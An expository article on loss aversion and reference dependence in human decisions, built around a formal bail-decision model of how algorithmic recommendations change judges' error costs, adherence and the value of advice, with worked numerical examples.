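# Reference dependence in human decisions and its effect on the value of AI advice

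## Advice, reference points and loss aversion

Reference dependence is the tendency to judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, so that the same result can feel like a gain to one person and a loss to another. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with gambles over money. It matters for AI advice because a recommendation gives the recipient a reference point. Someone who overrules a machine and turns out to be wrong can see what would have happened if they had followed it. If that comparison makes the error hurt more, the person will follow the machine more often than its accuracy justifies and will set aside information about the case that the machine lacks.

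A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial or hold them in jail might see a one-word recommendation from a risk assessment program, "release" or "jail". That word can change the decision in two ways. First, it gives the judge information, because the program draws on a large database of past defendants. A "jail" recommendation is therefore a reason to think the risk is higher than it looked in the courtroom. Second, it can make a mistake worse for the judge, even if the judge's estimate of the risk stays the same. A judge who releases someone against a "jail" recommendation, and then learns that the defendant committed a crime, may face an audit or public criticism, or may feel worse than if there had been no recommendation.

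*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a formal model of this second effect. Recommendation dependence is any effect a recommendation has on how bad errors feel, as distinct from its effect on beliefs. Understanding how it changes decisions requires first knowing how a person would decide without it.

### The decision threshold without advice

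In this decision, jail is the safe option and release is the risky one, because release does harm if the defendant commits a crime or fails to appear in court. Jail is the wrong choice if the defendant would have done neither.

| | Case would turn out bad | Case would turn out well |
|---|---|---|
| Release (risky option) | Miss, cost c_M | No error |
| Jail (safe option) | No error | False alarm, cost c_F |

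Suppose the judge puts the probability of a bad outcome at p. Releasing then costs p × c_M on average, and jailing costs (1 − p) × c_F. Releasing is the better choice as long as

p × c_M ≤ (1 − p) × c_F,

which rearranges to

p ≤ c_F / (c_F + c_M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the highest probability of a bad outcome at which the person still takes the risky option. Suppose a judge thinks a miss (releasing a defendant who goes on to offend) is four times as bad as a false alarm (jailing one who would not have offended). The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the judge should release everyone whose risk is 20% or less. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, and it would be 0.5 if they were equally bad.

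The costs of errors are value judgments. In the model, the designer makes these judgments and decides what the machine tells the human. The designer wants a low expected loss, which is the average cost of the errors that the human and the machine make together, counted at the designer's costs. The value of advice is the expected loss when the human decides alone minus the expected loss when the human has the advice, so a positive value means that the advice helps.

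### Why advice cannot hurt someone who only updates beliefs

A judge who faces the same losses of 1 and 4 sees a group of defendants who all look alike, each with a 30% risk. That risk is above the threshold of 0.2, so the judge acting alone jails them all. Seventy percent of them would have caused no trouble, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 per defendant.

Now suppose a program splits the group into equal halves, recommending release for defendants whose true risk is 10% and jail for those whose true risk is 50%. The judge releases the first half, at an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and jails the second half, at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The average is 0.45, so the advice is worth 0.25 per defendant. A weaker program might only separate risks of 25% from risks of 35%. Both are above the threshold, so the judge still jails everyone, the expected loss stays at 0.7, and the advice is worth nothing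 but does no harm.

This holds for any program, however crude. The judge can always ignore the recommendation, and ignoring it leaves the expected loss where it was. The judge changes a decision only when the revised probability makes the other option cheaper on average. Write H for what the judge knows about the case and R for the recommendation. Choosing the best action separately for each value of R cannot do worse than choosing one action for all of them, so

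E[ min E(loss | H, R) ] ≤ E[ min E(loss | H) ],

where each minimum is over the two actions. As McLaughlin and Spiess put the same point, any correctly interpreted recommendation weakly improves the loss when the recommendation does not affect preferences. The guarantee concerns averages. One in ten of the defendants in the low-risk half will still turn out badly.

The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the judge reads the advice correctly. Suppose the judge has the weaker program but mistakes it for the stronger one. The judge then releases defendants who carry a 25% risk, believing they carry 10%, for an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, and jails the others for a loss of 0.65. The average loss rises to 0.825, so the advice is worth −0.125. This is overtrust and involves no reference point, so following bad advice too often is not enough to show recommendation dependence.

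The other condition is that the judge weighs errors as the designer does, and weighs them the same way with the advice as without it. Recommendation dependence violates this condition. When the judge gives extra weight to errors made against the recommendation, the judge can no longer ignore the recommendation without penalty, so the proof fails at its first step.

### Gains, losses and λ

Institutions can use audits and blame to make such errors worse for the people who make them. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory, provides the psychological reason to expect the same effect. In prospect theory, people care about gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than final wealth as in expected utility theory, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

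Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory the form that most later work uses. The value of an outcome x, measured from the reference point, is

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss.

Exponents below 1 produce diminishing sensitivity, so the step from $0 to $10 feels larger than the step from $1,000 to $1,010. The factor λ measures loss aversion. A loss weighs as much as an equal gain when λ = 1 and twice as much when λ = 2. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. The bail model omits these weights.

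In a bet on a coin flip, a person wins some amount on heads and loses $100 on tails. With both exponents set to 1 for simplicity, the loss counts as 100λ, so a person with λ = 2 needs a possible win of at least $200 to accept the bet. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford how large the win would have to be, and the median answer was $202. It was $61 for a possible loss of $25 and $280 for a possible loss of $150.

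Another pair of their questions shows that loss aversion depends on the reference point. The students compared a coin flip between losing $20 and winning $50 with a coin flip between losing $50 and winning some larger amount. The median student wanted to win $62 more in the second gamble to make up for the extra $30 loss. The other question raised every fixed amount by $70, which kept the differences between them the same but meant that neither gamble could lose money. The median student then wanted only $29 more to make up for a worst outcome that was $30 lower.

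Tversky and Kahneman fitted the whole model to each student's choices and found a median λ of 2.25 and a median exponent of 0.88. Researchers still use 2.25 as a standard value, although it comes from 25 students who were each paid a flat $25 regardless of what they chose.

### What people compare outcomes with

In the laboratory, experimenters usually set the reference point at zero, meaning the subject's position before the gamble. This status quo is the oldest candidate for the reference point. In decisions at work, the reference point is less obvious. A manager who sets clearance prices, for instance, might measure a price cut from last week's price rather than from the price a program recommends.

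In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) argued that the reference point is what a person recently expected to get, rather than the status quo. In their model, utility combines the ordinary value of an outcome with a gain or loss relative to that expectation. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 feels a loss, even if that is far more than they had before. Someone who misses a concert they had counted on attending is worse off than someone who never expected to go, and a theory based on the status quo cannot explain that difference. Kőszegi and Rabin also pointed out that most experiments cited as evidence for the status quo are equally consistent with expectations, since the subjects probably expected to keep what they had.

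In their account, the relevant beliefs are those the person held between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome. A person who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected $100 will not arrive adjusts the belief at once but still feels the loss. This seems to mean that a recommendation can become a reference point by this route only if it changes what the person expects, and does so early enough.

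The remaining candidate for the reference point is a default, or a recommendation that people treat as one. The person compares an outcome with what the suggested option would have brought in the same case. McLaughlin and Spiess assume this and work out what follows. Neither the coin flips nor the theory of expectations establishes it.

Expectations are the most directly tested reference point, but for years the results were mixed. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*. Earlier tests assumed that everyone is loss averse, but some people may weigh gains more heavily than losses. Those people should respond to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so the average response can be near zero even when the theory is right.

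Two experiments with 1,524 subjects in all measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before testing the theory. In the experiment on effort, 500 subjects chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning $0.20 per line. Otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. In one condition they had a 45% chance of $20 and a 5% chance of nothing, and in the other these chances were reversed. An extra line added the same expected pay in both conditions, so a person who does not compare pay with expectations should choose the same amount of work in each. A loss-averse person who does make that comparison should work more when the $20 is more likely.

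About three quarters of the subjects were loss averse and one quarter gain-seeking. The more loss averse people were, the more strongly they tended to respond to raised expectations, as Kőszegi and Rabin's model implies. In one of the two experiments, however, the gain-seeking subjects responded in the same direction as the rest, only less strongly, whereas the model predicts that they would respond in the opposite direction. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations matter, but that other factors, such as the status quo and anchoring, may matter too.

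### How large and how common loss aversion is

The broadest estimate of λ comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024). It collected 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields, reported between 1992 and 2017. The mean λ was 1.955, a little below the earlier estimate of 2.25, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

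The distribution behind this mean is skewed. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the discussion paper that preceded the article, reported a median of 1.69, with 93.9% of the estimates above 1. Each estimate usually describes a whole group of subjects, so this does not mean that 94% of people are loss averse. Earlier, narrower reviews found lower values. One reanalyzed the raw data behind 19 estimates from gambling experiments and arrived at 1.31. Another, on consumers' brand choices, found 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies. Studies also define λ differently, and no meta-analysis can fully correct for results that were never written up.

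Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general effect. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. One problem is that the results of the usual experiments have a second explanation. A person who turns down a fair coin flip may dislike losing money, or may just prefer to leave things as they are. The same ambiguity arises with advice, since a person who goes along with a default may be avoiding a loss or avoiding the trouble of changing it. Simonson and Kivetz (2018) replied in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth* that Gal and Rucker's conclusion was overstated but that their overall message was worthwhile.

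Mrkva and colleagues (2020) argued that loss aversion is real but depends on circumstances. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate their result, under *Moderating Loss Aversion*. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) reproduced the original finding with the original method. They then ran five studies with 2,001 participants in which gains and losses had the same range and appeared in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts. So at least some of the loss aversion in the literature may come from how experimenters laid out the choices.

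Measured loss aversion also depends on who takes part. *Looming Large or Seeming Small* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,000 people in representative samples of the US population, with real money at stake. One question offered a coin flip between winning $10 and losing $12, a bet that loses money on average. Of those in the representative sample who were offered the bet, 60% took it, compared with 28% of a group of undergraduates. Economists asked to forecast the results had guessed about 30% for both groups. When no loss was possible, the wider public was more cautious than the students, so a general taste for gambling does not explain the difference. Across all the questions, about half the population was loss tolerant, with λ below 1.

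If λ is below 1, the argument from loss aversion reverses. Doing worse than the recommendation would then matter less to the person than doing better than it by the same amount, so we would expect them to overrule the machine too readily. But judges and doctors are probably closer to the students than to the general public. Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion is more common among people with high cognitive ability, and only 31% of the college graduates under 35 in their sample were loss tolerant.

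*Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion* (2026) draws on interviews with business owners and managers and on thousands of staffing decisions at a retail chain. In the interviews, 74% of respondents had a λ above 1 and 30% had one above 3. Loss aversion rose with market experience, which counts against the idea that practice reduces it. In the staffing decisions, loss aversion was stronger on slow days with small management teams and disappeared on busy days, so even within one company a single λ would misdescribe the managers on some days.

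## A judge advised to release or jail: how advice changes the cost of each error

McLaughlin and Spiess treat the bail decision as a game between the designer and the judge. They have revised the model since 2022, most recently in October 2025 according to Jann Spiess's page on RePEc, an index of economics papers. The set-up below comes from the January 2024 version.

### Who knows what

The judge and the program have some of the same information about each defendant, such as the charge, the defendant's age and any criminal record. The judge also has private information, perhaps from how the defendant answered questions in court, and the program has private information from its database of past cases.

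The game has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a rule that turns the program's information into a single word, "release" or "jail".
2. The judge sees the case file, the defendant and the word.
3. The judge releases the defendant or holds them in jail.
4. The case turns out well or badly, which determines whether the decision was an error.

The judge knows the rule that produces the recommendation but not the data behind it. Knowing the rule lets the judge work out how much a "jail" recommendation should raise the estimated risk on average, but not whether a particular defendant narrowly missed a "release" recommendation or has a very high predicted risk.

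A false alarm costs the designer c_F and a miss costs c_M, whatever the program recommended. The judge assigns the same costs but adds an extra cost to errors made against the advice, Δ_F for a false alarm after "release" and Δ_M for a miss after "jail".

| | Designer's loss | Judge's loss after "release" | Judge's loss after "jail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | c_M | c_M | c_M + Δ_M |
| False alarm | c_F | c_F + Δ_F | c_F |
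| No error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A judge who overrules the program and turns out to be right bears no extra cost. The designer leaves the extra costs out of the expected loss, so they matter to the designer only because they change what the judge does.

Let p be the judge's estimate of the risk after reading the recommendation. After "jail", releasing costs the judge p × (c_M + Δ_M) on average, and jailing costs (1 − p) × c_F. The judge therefore releases only if

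p ≤ c_F / (c_F + c_M + Δ_M).

After "release", the extra cost falls on jailing instead, and the judge releases if

p ≤ (c_F + Δ_F) / (c_F + c_M + Δ_F).

If both extra costs are zero, each formula reduces to the threshold without advice, c_F / (c_F + c_M). A positive Δ_M lowers the threshold after "jail", and a positive Δ_F raises the threshold after "release". Both changes make the judge more likely to follow the program's recommendation.

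### Deriving the extra costs from loss aversion

So far the extra costs could be any size, but in prospect theory their size depends on λ. The judge compares each outcome with what the recommended option would have produced, and a shortfall counts λ times as much as an equal gain.

For example, the program recommends jail, the judge releases the defendant anyway, and the defendant commits a crime. Jail would have cost nothing, so the judge has fallen short by c_M, which feels like λc_M. If the defendant causes no trouble, jail would have been a false alarm, and the judge has gained c_F by avoiding it. The full set of gains and losses is:

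| Recommendation | Decision | Case turns out badly | Case turns out well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | Jail | 0 | 0 |
| Jail | Release | −λc_M | +c_F |
| Release | Release | 0 | 0 |
| Release | Jail | +c_M | −λc_F |

A judge who follows the advice always scores zero, even when the advice is wrong, because the judge's outcome is the same as the reference point. If the judge releases a defendant on the program's recommendation and then learns of a new crime, the judge has done no worse than the recommendation.

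This looks like a different model from the one with extra costs, in which a judge who follows bad advice still bears the ordinary cost of the error. But it leads to the same choices. Write L(A) for the designer's loss from the judge's action in a given case, and L(R) for the designer's loss from the recommended action. The judge's felt loss is then

L(A) − L(R) + (λ − 1) × max(0, L(A) − L(R)).

The judge's choice has no effect on L(R), so that term drops out of any comparison between releasing and jailing. What remains is the designer's loss, L(A), plus λ − 1 times any shortfall from the recommendation. The shortfall is c_M for a miss after "jail" and c_F for a false alarm after "release", so

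Δ_F = (λ − 1)c_F and Δ_M = (λ − 1)c_M.

If λ = 1, both extra costs are zero. The judge still compares each outcome with the recommendation, but the comparison does not affect the decision. In this model, a reference point therefore distorts choices only if the judge is also loss averse.

### The two thresholds

With these extra costs, the judge releases after "jail" if

p ≤ c_F / (c_F + λc_M),

and after "release" if

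p ≤ λc_F / (λc_F + c_M).

For the judge who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, c_F = 1 and c_M = 4, and the threshold without advice is 20%. With λ = 2, the threshold falls to 1/9 (about 11%) after "jail" and rises to 1/3 (about 33%) after "release".

Suppose a judge reads the recommendation "jail" and puts the defendant's risk at 15%. Under the designer's costs, releasing is better because its average cost is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, compared with 0.85 for jailing. But the judge compares both options with the recommendation, so jailing scores zero. Releasing offers an 85% chance of a gain of 1 and a 15% chance of a loss that feels like 8, which averages 0.85 − 1.2 = −0.35, so the judge jails the defendant.

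The opposite mistake happens when a defendant with a 25% risk gets a "release" recommendation. The designer's expected loss is 0.75 from jailing and 1 from releasing. To the judge, jailing means a 25% chance of gaining 4 and a 75% chance of a loss that feels like 2, an average of −0.5, so the judge releases the defendant.

These mistakes affect defendants between 11% and 20% who get a "jail" recommendation and defendants between 20% and 33% who get a "release" recommendation. Everyone else gets the decision that the designer would want, given what the judge knows. The width of the affected range depends on λ:

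| λ | Threshold after "jail" | Threshold after "release" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.31 | 16% | 25% |
| 1.955 | 11% | 33% |
| 2.25 | 10% | 36% |
| 10 | 2% | 71% |

The value 1.955 is the mean from the broadest meta-analysis, and 1.31 comes from the narrower reanalysis of gambling experiments. Even the lower value moves the threshold by four or five percentage points. For a loss-tolerant judge with λ = 0.5, the thresholds are in the reverse order.

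The extra cost is a multiple of the ordinary cost, so the error with the larger ordinary cost also has the larger extra cost. Here Δ_F is 1 and Δ_M is 4. For this reason, McLaughlin and Spiess concentrate on Δ_M when a miss is the worse error, and they set Δ_F to zero in their main worked example.

The derivation only partly supports that simplification, since a larger extra cost does not necessarily move the threshold further. Without advice, the threshold is odds of 1 to 4 that the case turns out badly. With λ = 2, a "jail" recommendation moves it to 1 to 8 and a "release" recommendation moves it to 1 to 2, a factor of two in each direction. In percentage points, the move after "release" is larger, 13 points against 9. If loss aversion were the only cause, judges would follow "release" too often as well as "jail".

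The exact figures also depend on which parts of prospect theory the model includes. It uses the reference point and loss aversion but leaves out diminishing sensitivity. With Tversky and Kahneman's median exponent of 0.88 and λ still at 2, the thresholds would rise to 13% and 37%, because diminishing sensitivity makes a miss count about 3.4 times as much as a false alarm instead of four times. Adding decision weights would change the figures again. A judge who overweights small probabilities, including a small chance of a miss, would be even less willing to release someone after "jail".

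### Why adherence rises, and where it stops

Adherence is how often the final decision matches the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for a fixed rule, raising Δ_M never lowers adherence to "jail" and raising Δ_F never lowers adherence to "release".

The judge's estimate of the risk depends on the case, the recommendation and the rule behind it. The extra costs affect none of these, so each defendant's estimated risk stays the same and only the threshold moves. If the threshold is lower after "jail", the judge still jails everyone they would have jailed before, and possibly some others. Adherence stays the same only if nobody's estimated risk lies between the old threshold and the new one. The result holds however the judge's information relates to the program's.

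One of their examples shows how large the change can be. Each defendant has two independent scores, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The judge knows one score and the program has the other. The defendant will offend if the two scores add up to 1 or more. Without advice, a defendant whom the judge scores at 0.2 has a 20% risk, because the program's score would have to be at least 0.8. The judge therefore releases everyone with a score up to 0.2.

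The program now recommends release when its score is 0.5 or less, and jail otherwise. A judge who reads "release" knows that the program's score lies between 0 and 0.5. A defendant whom the judge scores at 0.6 will then offend only if the program's score is between 0.4 and 0.5. That is a fifth of the possible range, so the risk is 20% and 0.6 becomes the new cutoff. By the same reasoning, the cutoff after "jail" falls to 0.1. Loss aversion then moves both cutoffs further.

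| | Cutoff after "release" | Cutoff after "jail" | Adherence to "release" | Adherence to "jail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60% | 90% |
| λ = 2 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 67% | 94% |

The program recommends release for half the defendants and jail for the other half, so overall adherence rises from 75% to about 81%. Most of the change in the judge's behaviour comes from the information in the advice. Advice to release moves the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.6 for a judge who only updates beliefs, and loss aversion adds another 0.07. A researcher therefore couldn't measure the distortion from the 81% adherence rate alone, and would also need to know what the judge would have done with the same information and no loss aversion.

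As the extra costs grow without limit, the probability of an error made against the advice falls to zero. With λ = 100, the judge overrules "jail" only for defendants with a risk of 0.25% or less, and overrules "release" only when the risk is above 96%. In the two-score example the judge is almost never that certain, so adherence approaches 100%. In other settings it can stay lower. For example, a doctor with a definitive test result can contradict a program's advice with no risk of being wrong, and will do so however large λ is.

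The same extra cost therefore matters little in clear cases and a great deal in uncertain ones, so McLaughlin and Spiess predict more recommendation dependence among people with less experience or less information about a case. Their λ could be the same as everyone else's, but more of their decisions are close to the threshold. The advice can raise the expected loss because the decisions it changes are ones in which the judge's private information pointed the other way.

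### Audits and public criticism

Even without loss aversion, an error can have worse consequences for a decision-maker who went against advice. In a malpractice case, a doctor may have to show that the treatment did not deviate from accepted practice, which is harder if the doctor ignored an algorithm that the hospital uses as standard. A manager who hires someone against the result of a pre-employment test has more to explain if the employee performs badly. People who evaluate judges look at the reasoning in their written opinions, not at how individual cases turn out. But evaluators may find the reasoning weaker if they know that the defendant went on to commit a crime.

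These penalties are often one-sided. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against the advice might have trouble with an insurer but is unlikely to be sued. A judge who jails a harmless defendant faces little criticism, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, a manager who rejects a good applicant never sees how well they would have worked. That is a better reason than loss aversion to set Δ_F to zero. With Δ_M = 4 and Δ_F = 0, the threshold is still 11% after "jail" but stays at 20% after "release".

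Given that difference, one-sided penalties cannot be the whole explanation if judges follow "release" too often as well as "jail". This test is not clean, though, because an institution might also blame the judge less for a miss that followed the program's advice. If the judge expected half the usual blame in that case, the miss would count as 2 instead of 4. The threshold after "release" would then be 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, the same as under loss aversion with λ = 2. Albright reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that bail decisions are consistent with recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions, which fits either explanation.

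The lack of feedback is also a problem for the psychological explanation. A judge who jails someone against a "release" recommendation never learns whether the decision was a false alarm, so any loss the judge feels must come from imagining what would have happened after release. A judge who releases someone can find out how the case ended and compare it with what jail would have brought. Loss aversion may therefore be weaker after a "release" recommendation than the formula implies, although the model gives both recommendations the same λ.

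### A flat cost for any departure from the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a judge who finds every departure from the advice costly, whether or not it leads to an error. A court might require a written justification each time a judge overrules the program, for instance. Let d be the cost of a departure. The judge then releases after "jail" if

p ≤ (c_F − d) / (c_F + c_M),

and after "release" if

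p ≤ (c_F + d) / (c_F + c_M).

The flat cost d can differ between the two recommendations, and the thresholds cannot go below 0 or above 1. The main results still hold, since a flat cost also lowers one threshold and raises the other. With c_F = 1 and c_M = 4, a cost of 0.44 for overruling "jail" and 0.67 for overruling "release" gives thresholds of 11% and 33%, respectively. A researcher who saw only these decisions could not tell this judge from one with λ = 2.

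The two models can predict different decisions when the judge is certain about the defendant. Suppose overruling "jail" costs 1.2 and the judge knows the defendant is harmless. Releasing costs 1.2 and jailing costs 1, so the judge follows advice they know to be wrong. A judge who bears extra costs only for errors would never do this, because releasing a harmless defendant is not an error. McLaughlin and Spiess consider the flat cost a less realistic description of psychology, but better suited to cases where a designer penalizes departures from the advice regardless of the outcome.

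Loss aversion and a flat penalty for overruling the advice also have different effects when the stakes change. If both errors become ten times as bad, the thresholds under loss aversion stay at 11% and 33%, because they depend only on how bad one error is relative to the other. With flat penalties of 0.44 and 0.67, the thresholds move to 19% and 21%, close to the 20% without advice. So if people follow the advice too closely in minor decisions but not in serious ones, the inconvenience of overruling it is a more likely cause than loss aversion.

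### What the model assumes about the judge

The model assumes that the judge knows the designer's rule and so interprets the recommendation correctly. A real judge might instead assume that the program recommends whatever it would do if it decided alone. In the two-score example, this would mean recommending release only when the program's score is 0.2 or less, although the actual limit is 0.5. A judge with λ = 1 who made this mistake would use a cutoff of 0.84 after "release" and 0.16 after "jail". Adherence to "release" would rise from 60% to 84%, much more than loss aversion raised it, while adherence to "jail" would fall from 90% to 84%.

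McLaughlin and Spiess mention two other ways a judge could misread the advice. The judge might understand only a simplified explanation of the rule, or might be unaware of their own recommendation dependence and so expect a rule designed for someone without it.

Another assumption is that the judge and the designer agree on c_F and c_M. If they disagree, recommendation dependence can improve decisions. Suppose the designer still thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but the judge thinks it is nine times as bad. The judge's threshold without advice is 10%, half of what the designer wants. With λ = 2, a "release" recommendation improves the judge's decisions by raising the threshold to 18%, close to the designer's 20%. However, a "jail" recommendation makes them worse by lowering the threshold to 5%.

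The designer could also care about the extra costs. A hospital, for example, might count its doctors' distress or legal exposure as a loss. If the designer counted these costs in full, the judge and the designer would agree about every decision, so there would be no excess adherence to correct. The advice could still do harm, because each error made against the advice would cost the designer more.

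The model's most questionable assumption is that the judge uses the recommendation as the reference point. Suppose the judge has always jailed defendants facing a certain charge and uses that practice as the reference point instead. With λ = 2, the threshold is then 11% whatever the program recommends. The advice can still change the judge's estimate of the risk, but not the cost of each error. The judge might also form an opinion before reading the advice and use that as the reference point. A judge who was leaning towards jail would then have a threshold of 11% after reading "release", rather than the 33% the model predicts, and would follow the program too little.

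McLaughlin and Spiess point to experiments in which people followed advice more closely if they saw it before making a provisional judgment. This fits the idea that the first option a person considers becomes the reference point. But it also fits ordinary anchoring, in which an early suggestion shifts the person's estimate of the risk without changing the cost of errors.

Many programs show a risk score instead of a worded recommendation, but a judge may still read a recommendation into it. If the judge treats any score above 20% as advice to jail, scores of 19% and 21% carry almost the same information but lead to very different thresholds, 33% and 11%. McLaughlin and Spiess also allow the extra cost to change gradually with the score. For example, if the extra cost of a miss is 4 times the score, it is 1.2 at a score of 30% and 3.6 at 90%.

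A separate model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) does not use a reference point. It describes a person's response by whether they comply with the algorithm and what they would decide without its recommendation. This leaves open whether they comply because of loss aversion, fear of blame or the effort of disagreeing.

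## What the advice is worth: expected losses worked out in numbers

Recommendation dependence changes the decision only for defendants whose estimated risk lies between the judge's threshold and the designer's, so all the expected loss it causes comes from those defendants.

### The cost of one changed decision

Write p* for the designer's threshold and p for the judge's estimate of the risk after reading a "jail" recommendation. Jailing the defendant instead of releasing them then changes the expected loss by

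(1 − p)c_F − p c_M = (c_F + c_M)(p* − p).

Each unnecessary jailing therefore adds more to the expected loss the further the defendant's risk lies below p*. With losses of 1 and 4 for the two errors, p* is 20%. Jailing someone with a 19% risk adds 0.05 to the expected loss, and jailing someone with a 15% risk adds 0.25. The largest addition is 0.44, for a defendant just above 11%, where a judge with λ = 2 starts to jail. After a "release" recommendation, the same judge instead releases some defendants whose risk is above p*, and the largest addition is 0.67, for a defendant with a 33% risk.

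The first decisions to change as λ rises above 1 are close calls, where the wrong choice loses little. If λ rises enough to move the threshold twice as far, about twice as many decisions change and the average loss from each doubles, so the total extra loss is roughly four times as large.

Every changed decision adds to the expected loss. For a fixed rule, the expected loss therefore never falls as the extra costs rise, as McLaughlin and Spiess prove.

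The damage also has an upper limit. A judge with λ above 1 overrules the program only when the evidence against a recommendation is stronger than the designer would require, so on average each overruling improves on the recommendation. The judge therefore never does worse than a clerk who carries out every recommendation. This means advice can do harm through recommendation dependence only if the clerk would do worse than the judge would without advice.

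### Two scores, equal costs

In the two-score example, the judge knows one score between 0 and 1, the program has another, and the defendant offends if the two scores add up to 1 or more. Suppose now that each kind of error carries a loss of 1. The threshold without advice is then 50%, and the expected loss is the share of decisions that are wrong.

Without advice, a defendant whom the judge scores at h has a risk of h. The judge releases everyone who scores 0.5 or lower and jails the rest, so the decision is wrong with probability h for those released and 1 − h for those jailed. The average probability of error is 1/4.

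The program recommends jail when its own score is above 0.5. When it does, a defendant with a score of h has a risk of 2h if h is at most 0.5, and is certain to offend if h is higher. A judge with λ = 1 releases when 2h is at most 1/2, so the cutoff is h = 1/4. Misses then make up 1/16 of these cases and false alarms another 1/16, for an expected loss of 1/8. The cases where the program recommends release are symmetric, so the overall expected loss is also 1/8.

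With λ = 2, the threshold after "jail" drops to 1/3 and the cutoff to 1/6. Misses fall to 1/36 but false alarms rise to 1/9, for a total of 5/36.

In 1,000 cases, the judge alone makes 250 errors. Advice reduces this to 125 if λ = 1 and to 139 if λ = 2. Loss aversion at λ = 2 changes 83 of the decisions, and the judge gets about 49 of those wrong, compared with about 35 without loss aversion.

For any λ, the expected loss is (1 + λ²) / (4(1 + λ)²), and the value of advice is λ / (2(1 + λ)²).

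| λ | Expected loss | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.31 | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.111 |
| 2.25 | 0.143 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.209 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.245 | 0.005 |

At λ = 2, the value of advice falls from 1/8 to 1/9, so the judge still gets about 89% of the benefit. A loss-tolerant judge with λ = 0.5 loses the same amount by overruling the program too readily. The advice never does harm here, because the clerk would also make 250 errors in 1,000 cases. As λ grows, the judge's decisions approach the clerk's and the value of advice approaches zero.

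The results are similar when the loss is 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. The judge alone has an expected loss of 0.40. Advice reduces it to 0.20 with λ = 1 and to 0.216 with λ = 2, so loss aversion removes 8% of the advice's value. This time the advice can become harmful, because a clerk following the same rule would release half the defendants and have an expected loss of 0.625. But the advice is harmful only when λ is above about 11, far higher than the usual estimates.

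These losses are small partly because the two scores together determine the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess also describe a noisier case, in which a defendant's risk is the average of the two scores. The program shows its full risk estimate, and the judge reads anything above 50% as advice to jail. With equal costs, the judge alone is wrong 37.5% of the time. Using both scores correctly lowers this only to 33.3%, because the scores no longer fully determine what the defendant will do. With λ = 2 after both kinds of advice, the error rate is 36.4%. The program's value falls from 0.042 to 0.011, a loss of about three quarters.

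The same λ raises the expected loss far more here because many more cases are close. Over half the defendants have a risk between 33% and 67% once the judge has seen the program's estimate, compared with one in six in the first example. Bail decisions are probably more like the noisy version, since no combination of records and courtroom impressions predicts an offence with certainty.

### How accurate the machine has to be

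Break-even accuracy is the accuracy at which advice is worth nothing. To calculate it, we assume that the judge's own probability of a bad outcome, q, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The machine is right with probability a, whether the outcome is good or bad, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Both kinds of error carry a loss of 1. The judge alone is wrong 25% of the time, as before.

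A "jail" recommendation multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by a / (1 − a). A judge with loss aversion λ releases only if the resulting odds are no higher than 1 to λ:

q / (1 − q) × a / (1 − a) ≤ 1 / λ.

This gives a cutoff for the judge's own probability of

k = (1 − a) / (1 − a + aλ).

The judge makes a miss after "jail" if q is below k, the outcome is bad and the machine recommended jail. Adding up a × q from 0 to k gives ak²/2. A false alarm after "jail" requires q above k, a good outcome and a wrong recommendation, which gives (1 − a)(1 − k)²/2. The two errors after "release" have the same probabilities with their roles exchanged, so the total is

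expected loss = ak² + (1 − a)(1 − k)²

= a(1 − a)[(1 − a) + aλ²] / (1 − a + aλ)².

With λ = 1 this is just a(1 − a).

| Machine accuracy | Expected loss, λ = 1 | Expected loss, λ = 2 | Value of advice, λ = 1 | Value of advice, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0 | −0.028 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.263 | 0.010 | −0.013 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.225 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.168 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
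| 90% | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.160 | 0.158 |

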